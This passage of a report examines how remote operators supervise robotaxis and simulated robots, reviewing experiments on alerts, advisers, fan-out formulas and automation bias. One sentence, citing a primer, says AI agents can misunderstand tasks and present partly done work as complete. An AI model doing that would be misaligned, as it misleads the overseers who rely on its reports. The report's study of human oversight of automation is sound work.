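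Another approach is to train a separate model to recognise when a robot needs help. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) did this for a robot arm whose control model turns camera images and instructions into movements. It compared a conformal threshold with a small network that tracks how the control model's uncertainty changes over a sequence. During failed attempts, the threshold triggered a help request at about 12% of steps and the network at about 47%. During successful attempts, the threshold triggered one at about 3% of steps and the network at about 5%.

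Those results required an expert to label every step as needing help or not. When the researchers trained the network only on whether each attempt had succeeded, it triggered help requests at about 10% of steps in failed attempts, no better than the threshold. The network also has no guarantees, and it too learned from past cases.

None of these methods can reliably detect a case that looks ordinary but isn't. A familiar van in a familiar lane gets a high confidence score even if there is a gas leak behind it. A fixed list of requests that always go to a person is therefore probably still worth having, even though it is crude. It could include requests involving school buses, emergency crews or a possible collision. The list needs no confidence estimate, but the car must still identify which requests belong on it.

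### What is left for operators

First-line resolution can make the urgency flags on the remaining requests more reliable. In the earlier set of 1,000 requests, 10 were urgent, and only about 15% of the aid's flags were right. If software first settled 900 of the harmless requests correctly, the same aid would flag 9 urgent requests and about 5 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be right. The actual gain would be smaller, because the harmless requests that software can't settle are likely to look more like urgent ones.

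The operators' remaining work gets harder, which reduces the gain in fan-out. In the earlier example of 9 minutes of running and 1 minute of help, settling 80% of requests would raise the fan-out from 10 to 46 if the remaining requests still took 1 minute each. If they take 2.5 minutes each, the fan-out rises only to 19. If operators also need another 30 seconds per request because they are out of practice, it rises only to 16.

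The 30-second figure is a guess, and none of the companies told the senator how handling times have changed as their software improved. Longer times seem likely, though. An operator who used to guide cars through roadworks ten times a week might now do it once, and new operators used to learn what a normal scene looks like from the easy cases. Long gaps between requests probably add to the problem. Interiano wrote that Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, day or night, and someone who gets a request at four in the morning, after an hour without one, may respond slowly at first.

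Training can replace some of the lost practice. Waymo replays real events in its simulations and recertifies its operators every six months, while May Mobility turns poorly handled sessions into simulations for its staff. A company could also send operators a random sample of requests its software could have settled. This takes some operator time, but it keeps people in practice and gives the company human answers to compare with the software's.

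Performance targets would also have to change. Waymo measures its operators on correctness and handling time. As software takes over the easy requests, the average handling time will rise even if operators work as well as before. A company that kept its old target would push them to rush through the requests its software couldn't answer.

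## Do these aids let one person supervise more robots?

The fan-out figures so far come from formulas that assume operators use an aid as its designer intended. Researchers have tested that assumption by giving volunteers between three and twelve robots, usually simulated, and comparing how well the volunteers did with and without an aid. The results are more mixed than the formulas imply. Showing people which robots have stopped usually helps them notice sooner, but software that picks the next robot for them has raised scores in some experiments and not in others.

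### A list of requests or one at a time

*Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, describes two experiments by researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers wanted to know whether software can direct a person's attention from robot to robot without making the person less effective. If it can, whoever runs a fleet could use an ordering rule from queueing theory and expect the calculated gain.

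In the first experiment, 30 people each ran three 15-minute missions in which six robots searched a simulated office building for victims. The robots followed set paths and got stuck at set points. Participants had to steer each stuck robot to the next point on its path, spot victims in the camera images, and mark them on a map. In one mission, participants got no alerts about failures. In another, a panel listed the state of all six robots. In the remaining mission, the panel showed only the robot that had failed earliest, and revealed the next one only after the participant had dealt with it.

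Failed robots went unnoticed for a total of 933 seconds with the full list, 1,120 with single alarms and 1,210 with no alarms. Six robots running for 15 minutes add up to 5,400 robot-seconds, so the share of time lost to unnoticed failures fell from about 22% with no alarms to 17% with the list. Single alarms were not significantly better than none. This difference between the two panels is surprising, because all the failures were equally hard to repair, so the order should not have mattered and the panels should have worked equally well. People with the list also turned to a robot sooner after a victim came into its camera's view.

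The area searched, the number of victims found and the participants' ratings of their workload did not differ significantly across the three conditions.

The second experiment used thirty participants, eight robots and four kinds of failure that took different amounts of time to repair. The researchers had timed the repairs beforehand with ten other people. A robot whose position had stopped updating on the map took longest to repair, while a robot stuck against an obstacle was among the quickest. The researchers used these times to add a panel that showed only the failure with the shortest expected repair, which in theory clears the most failures in a given time.

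| Average per mission | Full list | One at a time, shortest repair first | One at a time, oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims in view but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False victim marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

People repaired about 13% more failures with the full list than with the oldest-first panel. Showing the shortest repair first closed most of that gap, but it did not beat letting people choose for themselves.

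The list seems to have had a drawback, since its users left the most victims unmarked. Lewis and colleagues suggest that these users put less effort into looking for victims, which was their main task. The number of victims found was about the same under all three panels, so a higher number of misses means that more victims came into view. Robots that get going again sooner pass more victims, which may also explain some of the extra misses.

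Lewis and colleagues propose two explanations for why single alarms did worse. When software chooses which robot comes next, the operator turns to that robot without knowing what was happening around it, and has to match the alarm to a camera picture and a place on the map. The order the software chooses may also conflict with the operator's plans, so the operator makes less use of it.

The evidence for lost awareness is mixed. In the second experiment, people with the list were the fastest to mark a victim once they had selected the robot, as this explanation predicts. In the first, they were the slowest, taking 17.6 seconds, compared with 16 for people shown single alarms and 14.9 for people shown none.

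The researchers have drawn different conclusions from the second experiment. Lewis and colleagues write that the results fail to confirm their hypothesis. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) had emphasised that the shortest-first panel matched the best condition on every measure except missed victims, and concluded that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively. Both statements fit the data. The shortest-first panel did little harm, but it brought no gain over a plain list, which a company would want before adopting it. *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) later compared the same two panels when the software sometimes failed to detect a fault, and found that the shortest-first panel gave stable performance at both levels of reliability.

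### Letting software choose the robot

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, began with evidence that people need help choosing. Sixteen people had supervised two, four, six and eight simulated robots that fetched tokens from a building. Each mission lasted 8 minutes, and the score was the number of tokens collected minus the robots still inside at the end. Scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight, people sent too many robots in and could not get them all out in time. They could have left two robots outside, but only three of the sixteen did something like that.

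The researchers used these sessions to build a computer model of the whole team and searched for the best order for serving the robots in each minute of the mission. According to the model, following that order would raise the score with eight robots by nearly three points.

Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in three modes. In manual mode, they chose which robot to help, with short messages showing what each one needed. In guided mode, the software highlighted the robots it recommended. In automatic mode, they pressed a "Next" button and the software chose the robot.

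The predicted gain did not appear. Scores did not differ significantly between the modes, and the average was lowest in automatic mode. With only twelve people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. But people also spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot in automatic mode than in manual mode, partly because they had to work out why they were looking at it. That delay was enough to cancel most of the benefit of a better order. When the researchers put the longer times into their model, its predictions agreed with the results.

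Small changes to the interface can make such predictions wrong. In the study, a computer upgrade had accidentally made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for one common task from 20 seconds to 15 and made the original forecast useless. Changing a fleet's video player or map could likewise invalidate an earlier estimate of how many robots an operator can handle.

Guided mode was a weak test of the advice because people mostly made their own choices. Those choices matched the software's recommendations about 60% of the time, compared with 50% in manual mode, where people couldn't see them. Even so, eight of the twelve liked guided mode best, and several said it had drawn their attention to a robot they might have missed. Eight of the twelve liked automatic mode least, although they rated their workload as lower in it.

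The experiment by Swamy and colleagues had the opposite result. Their software learned from each operator's own choices among four robots. Twelve people supervised twelve robots in a video-game maze, either choosing robots themselves or letting the software switch them to a new one at regular intervals. Automatic switching significantly improved the team's score, but the effect was modest. The published test result implies that it accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores that remained after allowing for practice.

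In a pilot study, Swamy's team also tried highlighting the recommended robot instead of switching to it automatically. Participants found the highlighting confusing and preferred automatic switching, the opposite of what Crandall and colleagues found.

Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Software trained on a person's own choices will tend to pick the robot that person would have picked, so it conflicts less with the operator's plans. An operator can also quickly understand what a robot in a small maze is doing, so a sudden switch is less disruptive than it is when the robot has a destination and a half-finished job. If the second difference matters more, automatic switching would work poorly for robotaxis, because the operator has to understand a whole street. Neither experiment can separate the effects of these two differences.

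Swamy's participants also overestimated how much the aid helped. On a seven-point scale, they rated their success at 3.9 with the aid and 2.3 without it. After they saw their scores, the ratings were 3.3 and 2.9, and the difference was no longer significant. A company that judged an aid by asking its operators could also overestimate its benefit.

### Advice about what to do next

The strongest results in favour of an aid come from software that recommends both which robot to attend to and what action to take. Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2017) tested such software with ten robots in *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*. For each action the operator could take, the software estimates how long an average person would need and how much the result would help the team. It then recommends the most valuable action in text and by recorded voice. The simplest version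 considers only the next action, while others look two or three actions ahead.

One set of experiments used a simulated warehouse where robots carry shelves to packing stations. The operator unloads the goods, packs the orders and deals with fallen items and stuck robots. Every operator had a log of the robots' requests in order of arrival, so the experiments compared the log alone with the log plus advice.

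- With one-step advice, 15 computer science students packed 24 of 26 orders on average, compared with 22 for 15 students who had no advice.
- In a second group of 30 such students, two-step advice led to 25 packed orders and one-step advice to 23.8.
- Among 30 students of other subjects, who worked through a different series of orders, three-step advice led to 21.2 packed orders and two-step advice to 18.4.

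All three differences were statistically significant. The first two are small, although with only 26 orders available there was little room for improvement. The computer science students followed the one-step advice 92% of the time but the two-step advice only 81% of the time, even though the two-step advice was better. Rosenfeld's team suspected that people had trouble seeing the reason for a recommendation whose benefit comes only later.

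A group that helped to train the software did much worse, packing fewer than 8 orders on average. Its adviser recommended tasks in the sequence in which they had become possible, and the researchers paid participants for each recommendation they followed as well as for each order they packed. The payment for following recommendations makes the comparison with the other groups unfair, but the result shows how much a poor sequence can reduce output when people have a reason to follow it. A company that rewarded operators for accepting recommendations would create a similar incentive.

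The other experiments involved search and rescue, and each person did the task once with the adviser and once without. Sixteen people in a simulated office building found an average of 37.7 objects with advice and 31.2 without. Another sixteen, in a simulated factory yard, found an average of 34.1 with advice and 30.1 without. Twelve people worked with ten real robots on an office floor for 15 minutes at a time and found an average of 14.1 objects with advice and 7 without.

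The score doubled with real robots, but the robots' idle time suggests that the advice let one person supervise only slightly more of them. Together, the ten robots stood idle for 3,244 seconds without advice and 2,720 seconds with it. Over a 900-second trial, that averages 3.6 idle robots without advice and 3.0 with it. The number of robots at work therefore rose from about 6.4 to 7.0, an increase in fan-out of roughly half a robot.

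Much of the higher score must have come from what the robots did while they worked. The adviser could tell the operator to spread out robots that were too close together, and the area they covered rose by about half. This advice helps with searching a building, but it would not help a robotaxi operator whose cars are on separate journeys. Rosenfeld and colleagues also suggest that people were more stressed with real robots, partly because they were afraid of damaging them, which left the adviser more to improve.

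Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance*, studied a harder kind of mission, in which communication with the robots comes and goes, so the supervisor has to consider both the last state a robot reported and the state it is probably in now. The software simulates how the mission might continue, warns of risks and suggests new tasks for the robots. Supervisors who received these alerts made faster decisions, and their missions went better. People who trusted automation more did better with the alerts, as one would expect when the alerts are good. The most agreeable and conscientious people also benefited most, but one study is not enough to justify choosing operators on that basis.

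None of these experiments used a language model, and FleetAgent's developers tested theirs without operators.

### Warnings with three robots and with six

An aid that lets one person supervise more robots should help most when there are many robots. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) varied both the number of robots and whether participants had an aid. They analysed results from 21 people, mostly students, who watched three or six simulated robots follow set paths on a map. Every 5 seconds, a robot chosen at random began to drift off its path. Six seconds later, it either stopped or returned to its path on its own, unless the participant had already redirected it. In half of the sessions, a list beside the map showed a warning as soon as a robot drifted.

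Without warnings, people took about 1.2 seconds longer to correct a drifting robot with six robots than with three, but with warnings, the number of robots made no significant difference. The warnings also reduced the median number of robots that stopped completely from two to zero in the six-robot sessions, but had no clear effect on stops in the three-robot sessions. These results are the most direct evidence in any of these experiments that an aid can prevent some of the decline in performance that comes with adding robots.

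The study is still weak evidence about how many robots one person can supervise, because its design kept the number of problems constant. One robot drifted every 5 seconds whether there were three robots or six, so each robot in the larger team failed half as often. Supervising six robots therefore meant watching more robots without making more repairs. In a real fleet, doubling the number of robots would roughly double the requests for help, and warnings don't shorten repairs. Warnings also had little effect on the score, adding about 170 points out of a possible 9,000, or 2%, with six robots.

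The warnings changed where people looked. More than half of the participants said that when warnings were on, they used the map mainly to steer robots back. One described attending to each warning as soon as it appeared and losing sight of the other robots. Relying on warnings this way works well as long as every problem produces one.

### Why the formulas overestimate fan-out

Bahodi's robots could often recover by themselves, but 17 of the 21 participants said they tried to correct drifting robots rather than wait. They didn't know whether a robot would recover, so they stepped in early. Olsen and Wood had noticed the same habit when measuring neglect time.

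*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) adds this to the theory by distinguishing how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. It concludes that older models overestimate fan-out.

In the earlier example, robots run for 9 minutes and then need 1 minute of help, so the usual formula gives a fan-out of 10. If the operator trusts the robots for only 4 minutes at a time and spends a minute on each check, the operator can keep up with only (4 ÷ 1) + 1 = 5 robots, and 5 of the 9 minutes that each robot could run alone go unused.

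Too much trust, by contrast, leaves robots waiting for help. Suppose the operator believes that the robots can run for 14 minutes without help and looks after fifteen of them in turn. Each robot works for 9 minutes, stands still for 5 and then gets its minute of help. If it also works while being helped, an average of ten robots are working at any moment. This is the same as the original fan-out, so the average doesn't show that each robot waits 5 minutes for help.

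If robots reliably request help when they need it, the operator no longer has to do this guesswork. That could be the largest benefit of the panels in Pittsburgh and of Bahodi's warnings, larger than any benefit from putting the requests in a better order. But the operator has to believe that a robot is fine when it hasn't requested help. An operator who keeps checking on those robots is still supervising five.

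Waiting lowers the estimate further. Bahodi and colleagues cite work in which Cummings and others added three kinds of delay to the fan-out formula: the time a robot spends in the queue, the time the operator needs to understand its situation, and the time it takes to correct the problem. This cut the estimated number of vehicles per operator by 36% to 67%. In the example, that would reduce a fan-out of 10 to roughly 3 to 6.

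That is close to what people have managed in experiments. Crandall's participants did best with 4 to 6 robots. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite one estimate of between 4 and a little over 9, depending on how independent the robots are and how difficult their surroundings are. They also cite a study in which performance dropped when the team grew from 8 robots to 12. These results suggest that a company should not plan its staffing from the formula alone, though they don't set a limit for robotaxis, which need help much less often than a robot in a rescue simulation.

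### Scores, waiting times and the safe ratio

The experiments measured different things, and an aid that improved one of them often left the others unchanged.

| Comparison | People | Robots | Task score | Attention to robots | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list or no alarms (Lewis and colleagues) | 30 | 6 | No clear change | Failures unnoticed for 23% less time | No clear change |
| Automatic or manual choice (Crandall and colleagues) | 12 | 8 | No clear change | 1.6 seconds longer on each robot | Lower |
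| Automatic or manual choice (Swamy and colleagues) | 12 | 12 | Higher | Not measured | Guiding robots felt easier |
| Advice or none, warehouse (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | 30 | 10 | 24 or 22 orders | Not reported | No clear change |
| Advice or none, real robots (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | 12 | 10 | 14.1 or 7 objects | 16% less idle time | Possibly lower |
| Warnings or none (Bahodi and colleagues) | 21 | 6 | About 2% higher | Corrections 2.1 seconds sooner | Lower |

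None of these columns gives a safe ratio of robots to operators. To estimate one, researchers would have to mark some requests as urgent, set a standard for handling them, and add robots until people could no longer meet it, both with the aid and without. For example, if operators could meet the standard with up to eight robots when using a plain list and up to twelve when using a ranked one, the aid would have raised the safe ratio by half. Most of these experiments kept the number of robots fixed, so they show whether people did better with the same number of robots. Readers have to infer whether those people could have handled more.

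It can be badly wrong to infer from a better score that one person can safely supervise more robots. Showing the shortest repair first helps clear many failures, but in the Pittsburgh experiment it put the robots that had vanished from the map at the back of the queue, because they took longest to repair. This loses a little time in a search simulation, but on a road, a vehicle whose position nobody knows may be the one that most needs attention.

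Lower workload could mean that operators have time for more robots, or that they are paying less attention to their current robots. Crandall's automatic mode reduced workload without improving the score, which is consistent with both explanations.

The volunteers were also mostly students with less than an hour of training, and they worked in sessions of 2.5 to 40 minutes in which something was always going wrong. Professional operators would probably choose among requests better than beginners, so a ranking aid would have less to improve. They also work long shifts with quiet periods, when even a simple alarm might help more than it did in a busy simulation.

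### What working fleets show

Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles per operator is several times the number of robots per person in any of these experiments. The company has not published what the ratio would be if the same operators worked without triage software, so the ratio is not proof that the software works.

How much these aids contribute to the ratio of cars to operators depends on how often the cars need a person. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds of an operator's time. If each car sent 1.4 requests an hour that a person had to answer, an operator with 43 cars would get 60 an hour and be busy half the time. Requests would often overlap, and good ranking and summaries could make a real difference. If each car sent one request every ten hours, the same operator would get about four an hour, or roughly two minutes of work. A plain list would be enough, and the ratio would be due almost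 entirely to the driving software. Waymo's staffing figure is compatible with either request rate.

The number of people on duty also depends on more than workload. A company needs enough people to cover breaks, outages and sudden surges, and enough with each certification. Waymo could therefore have the same ratio of operators to vehicles on a quiet afternoon and during a power cut, but have more operators than it needs in the first case and too few in the second.

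The number of robots per operator rose at Woowa Brothers, which runs delivery robots in Seoul, after the company stopped having people watch every robot. This agrees with the experiments, where aids have helped most by removing the need to watch for failures. Other changes at the company may account for part of the rise.

Robotaxi companies probably already have records that could settle some of this, but all seven that Senator Markey asked did not disclose their intervention rates. They may have withheld them for commercial reasons, since the rate would show competitors how good a company's driving software is. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether an operator with 43 cars is nearly idle or close to the limit. Finding a safe ratio of cars to operators would also require knowing how long urgent requests waited and how many of the operators' answers were right.

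## When do operators accept a recommendation without checking it?

An operator who approves every proposed plan after two seconds appears extremely productive. If each robot runs for 9 minutes before it needs help, two-second approvals give a fan-out of 271, whether or not the operator looked at the street before approving.

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice even though other available evidence contradicts it. For example, an operator might approve a plan to pass a lorry while the video shows a cyclist in the oncoming lane. In an *error of omission*, a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, an operator might miss a child whom the written summary left out.

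### Students with a mostly reliable aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over 8 minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone, where it stayed for 10 seconds, or when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

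Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the gauges and the map were always correct but the aid could be wrong. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none.

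On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. People may therefore fail to check an aid even when they underestimate its accuracy.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events where the aid was right, and about 6 more wrong among the 12 where it was wrong. The aid therefore does net harm if an error made when it is wrong is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as one made when it is right. A robot fleet could easily exceed that ratio, since an ordinary error may only delay a car while a wrong plan can injure someone. Students with the aid also found the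 task just as difficult as those without it, and their tracking was no better, so there is no sign that the aid freed attention for more work.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine-fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of a fire. Almost all of them shut down an engine anyway, although they later said in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

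In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research and concluded that both errors affect experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals. They attributed the errors mainly to attention, because people with several tasks look less often at the automated one. Even when people do look at a contradictory reading, they can discount it or fail to take it in.

The 10-second limit and the competing task make Skitka's experiment fairly similar to remote assistance. The main difference is that her students could check the aid at a glance against gauges they knew to be right. A remote operator has to judge a street from compressed video, so checking takes longer and leaves more doubt. Operators might check less often than the students did, although they also have more reason to be careful, since they can hurt people and lose their certification if they make a mistake.

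### When the alarm sounds and when it is silent

*Compliance* means acting on an alarm, as when an operator opens a request at once after a triage aid flags it. *Reliance* means not checking the underlying evidence when the alarm is silent, as when the operator lets unflagged requests wait. In Meyer's theory, which underlies these terms, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

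*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two effects are separate. Thirty-two students each completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, in which they tracked a moving target and watched a gauge designed to be hard to read. In 40 of the trials, the gauge left its safe range (a failure). One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of alarm they had.

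| Alarm | Average response time (seconds) | Detection score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 | 2.61 |

False alarms reduced compliance. Students who had heard many false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a correct one, about four times as long as students with the perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they agreed with 35% of the false alarms. They were significantly worse at detection than students who had no alarm.

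Misses reduced reliance, as the theory predicts. Students whose alarm missed some failures kept watching the gauge when the alarm was silent. They overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed, but their tracking suffered. When the alarm sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, as fast as any other students, because it gave no false alarms.

The two effects were not fully separate, however. Students whose alarm often went off falsely also tracked badly while it was silent, although silence always meant that the gauge was fine. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had earlier recorded eye movements in a similar task, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, and found that frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the gauges and away from their other work. Dixon and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying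 that people decide the whole system is unreliable.

The 5% is much lower than the 41% of unannounced events that Skitka's students missed, most likely because the aid's silence was misleading more often in the miss-prone group. There, 32 of 72 silent trials contained a failure, so people who watched the gauge often found one. Skitka's aid failed to announce only six events in 100. In the earlier example of 1,000 help requests, one of the 941 unflagged requests was urgent, and an operator would have to look through hundreds of non-urgent ones to find it. As an aid gets better, people have less reason to look for its remaining misses, and they probably catch fewer of them.

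Operators may trust the flags in that example too little. Dixon's false-alarm group slowed down even though 56% of its alarms were right, and only 15% of the triage aid's flags are right. An operator could therefore respond slowly to flagged requests and also overlook the unflagged urgent one in the same shift.

A well-known rule of thumb from a later review by Wickens and Dixon is that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. The rule could mislead a robot company that applies it to overall accuracy. The triage aid sorts 949 of the 1,000 requests correctly, far above 70%, but most of its flags are wrong.

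### RoboLeader

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013) reprints two experiments by Chen and Barnes with simulated ground robots. Participants watched video from several robots and searched for armed insurgents. A program called RoboLeader proposed a new route when a robot met an obstacle or news arrived of a dangerous area. Participants could accept the route with one click or change it.

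In the first experiment, RoboLeader's route advice was always right. Thirty people, half of them with RoboLeader, supervised four robots in one mission and eight in another. Missions took 20.7 minutes on average with RoboLeader and 23.8 without, excluding the time people spent changing routes. But the advice did not make it easier to watch eight video feeds. With RoboLeader, people found 77% of targets when supervising four robots and 63% when supervising eight, almost the same drop as without it (75% to 61%).

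The second experiment tested imperfect advice. Forty people each supervised four robots while monitoring gauges and answering spoken questions. The researchers divided them into four groups of ten.

- Two groups had a RoboLeader prone to false alarms. It proposed a route for all five real events in a mission, and also proposed one or four unnecessary routes.
- Two groups had a RoboLeader prone to misses. It proposed routes for either eight or two of the ten real events and left the rest to the participant.

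Participants could easily check a proposal, because every real event had an icon on the map and the false ones had none.

Averaged over both levels of reliability, people in the false-alarm groups changed 97% of the routes that needed changing, compared with 71% in the miss-prone groups, and found 84% of the targets, compared with 59%. However, people in the miss-prone groups correctly answered 35% of the questions about the overall situation, compared with 20% in the false-alarm groups. Chen and Barnes infer that people in the miss-prone groups watched the map more closely, in case RoboLeader had missed something, and so had less attention left for the video.

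Misses did more damage than false alarms here, whereas the opposite was true in Dixon's experiment. The design probably explains part of the difference. The false-alarm groups had a ready-made route for every real event and faced half as many events. Four unnecessary proposals in a half-hour mission are also much less of a nuisance than 32 false alarms in 40 minutes. The scores don't measure how often people accepted an unnecessary route, so we can't tell from them whether people checked the proposals.

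The two miss-prone groups better show how people respond to a more reliable aid. When RoboLeader proposed routes for two of the ten events, people dealt with 6.6 on average, so they handled at least 4.6 without its help. When it proposed routes for eight, people dealt with 7.6. They left some of the proposed routes unused, found almost none of the two events it had missed, or both. With routes proposed for six more events, people handled only one more. A company that calculates its gain in fan-out from the software's accuracy alone would expect a much larger increase.

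*Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared failure alarms that were 90% and 50% reliable. With the more reliable alarms, people repaired more failed robots and turned to them sooner, but reported a higher workload because they had more alerts to handle.

### Advice from language models

The advice in these experiments was simple, such as "press this button" or a line on a map. A language model can produce a whole paragraph in which nearly everything is right. Data & Society's primer *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that supervising AI agents is neither easy nor natural, and that developers have to build in ways for people to do it. Agents can misunderstand what the user wants, lose track of the context or fail when using a tool, and a task that looks complete may be only partly done.

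The primer makes its argument without testing operators, but it identifies a real difference from the older experiments. Skitka's students had to compare one instruction with one gauge. An operator who reads "the lorry is parked with its hazard lights on; pass it using the oncoming lane" has to check whether the lorry is parked, whether the lane is clear and whether using it is legal. An operator who confirms the first two from the video may assume the third. Such advice is probably harder to check than a gauge, so people may miss even more errors in it. But a written reason can also help an operator notice a false assumption in the plan. Measuring which effect is larger would take a trial in which operators have only seconds to review such plans, some of them wrong.

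### What an approval rate can show

An operator who approves 99% of plans may be doing the job well. If 98% of 1,000 plans are right, an operator who checks perfectly will approve 980, one who catches half of the wrong plans will approve 990, and one who never checks will approve all 1,000. A manager who doesn't know how many plans were wrong can't tell from the approval rate how well an operator checks. The rate would also fall if the software got worse or if an operator started to reject good plans.

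Testing operators with deliberately wrong advice gives much stronger evidence. Skitka's team knew which six instructions were wrong, so they could count how many each student followed. A robot company could do the same in a simulator, but it would need a fair number of wrong plans, because an operator who rejects all 20 in a test could still have a true approval rate for such plans as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The wrong plans also have to resemble the software's real mistakes, because operators who reject a plan to drive into a wall may still approve one to pass a school bus with its stop sign out.

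Decision times can show that an operator didn't check a recommendation if the check takes a known minimum time. If the oncoming lane becomes visible only 4 seconds into a video clip, an operator who approves the plan after 2 seconds can't have checked the lane. Without a known minimum, a fast response proves less. In Dixon's study, students with an alarm responded in about half the time that students without one needed, so they had probably stopped reading the gauge before they responded, but they lost nothing by trusting the alarm because it was never wrong. A slow approval doesn't prove that the operator checked, since the operator may have been looking at another car.

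To find out whether the aid causes the errors, researchers also need to test people who do the same task without it. In Skitka's study, operators with the aid missed 41% of certain events, while the comparison group without it missed only 3%, so the events were not simply hard to see.

### Remedies and their evidence

The simplest remedy is to tell people to check. Skitka tested this in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, others were told they must verify every instruction from the aid, and the rest were also told about the two errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction on the screen.

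The on-screen reminder had no significant effect, and neither did a second person. Students who had learned about the two errors followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 55% of those who had only heard that they must verify and 64% of those with the usual instructions. None of the measures reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed. It is easier to remember to check an instruction on the screen than to look for a problem that nobody has mentioned. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. That is a little too pessimistic for errors of commission, but training is clearly not enough if students still follow 43% of the wrong instructions.

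Showing operators the reasons for a recommendation has mixed results. Wright (2016) had people guide a convoy of three vehicles while RoboLeader suggested changes of route. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* describes a version in which RoboLeader was right 66% of the time and people saw no reasons, some reasons or more detailed ones. Reasons helped modestly, but people became complacent again when the additional information was ambiguous. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems reports a clearer benefit from a series of US Army experiments with teams of unmanned vehicles, in which people were better at accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones when the software revealed more about its reasoning. A short reason that the operator can compare with the video is probably more useful than a long one. For example, "lorry has not moved for 40 seconds" is easier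 to check than "situation may involve a delivery".

A general warning that the aid can be wrong does little, since the students in Skitka's study had such a warning and still followed most of the wrong instructions. A confidence level for each proposal could help more, because it would show operators which proposals to check. But operators may then stop checking high-confidence proposals, including wrong ones.

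Operators can also give their own answer before they see the software's. This prevents the proposal from influencing their first look, but it means doing the whole job by hand. In a quicker version, the operator would answer one question about the scene, such as whether the oncoming lane is clear, before seeing the plan. Unlike the word "Verify", a question requires an answer, so the operator has some reason to look. But people can also click through a question without looking, especially if the answer is nearly always the same.

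Withholding the proposal on some requests keeps operators in practice and forces them to look at those requests, but they can still accept proposals on the other requests without looking.

### What checking costs in fan-out

All of these remedies except training take time on each request. The table applies the earlier figures for proposed plans (10 seconds to check one, 40 seconds to devise one instead, 80% of proposed plans right) to robots that run for 9 minutes between requests. It assumes that operators catch every wrong plan they check and that their own plans are always right.

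| Way of working | Average seconds per request | Fan-out, rounded down | Wrong plans that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proposals | 40 | 14 | 0% |
| Operator checks every proposal | 18 | 31 | 0% |
| Same, plus 4 seconds to read the reasons | 22 | 25 | 0% |
| Same as the second row, but one request in five has no proposal | 22.4 | 25 | 0% |
| Operator answers first, then spends 5 seconds comparing | 45 | 13 | 0% |
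| Operator checks only proposals marked as doubtful | 10 | 55 | 5% |
| Operator approves everything after 2 seconds | 2 | 271 | 20% |

The sixth row shows a hypothetical case in which the software marks 25 of every 100 plans as doubtful, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones, and the operator approves each of the other 75 after 2 seconds.

Reading reasons and withholding some proposals each reduce the fan-out from 31 to 25, so operators keep most of the benefit of the aid. Answering first removes the whole benefit, because the operator does the same work as without proposals and then has to compare the two answers. The two highest fan-outs both come from operators who don't check, so a company that judges an aid by its fan-out would favour the least careful ways of working.

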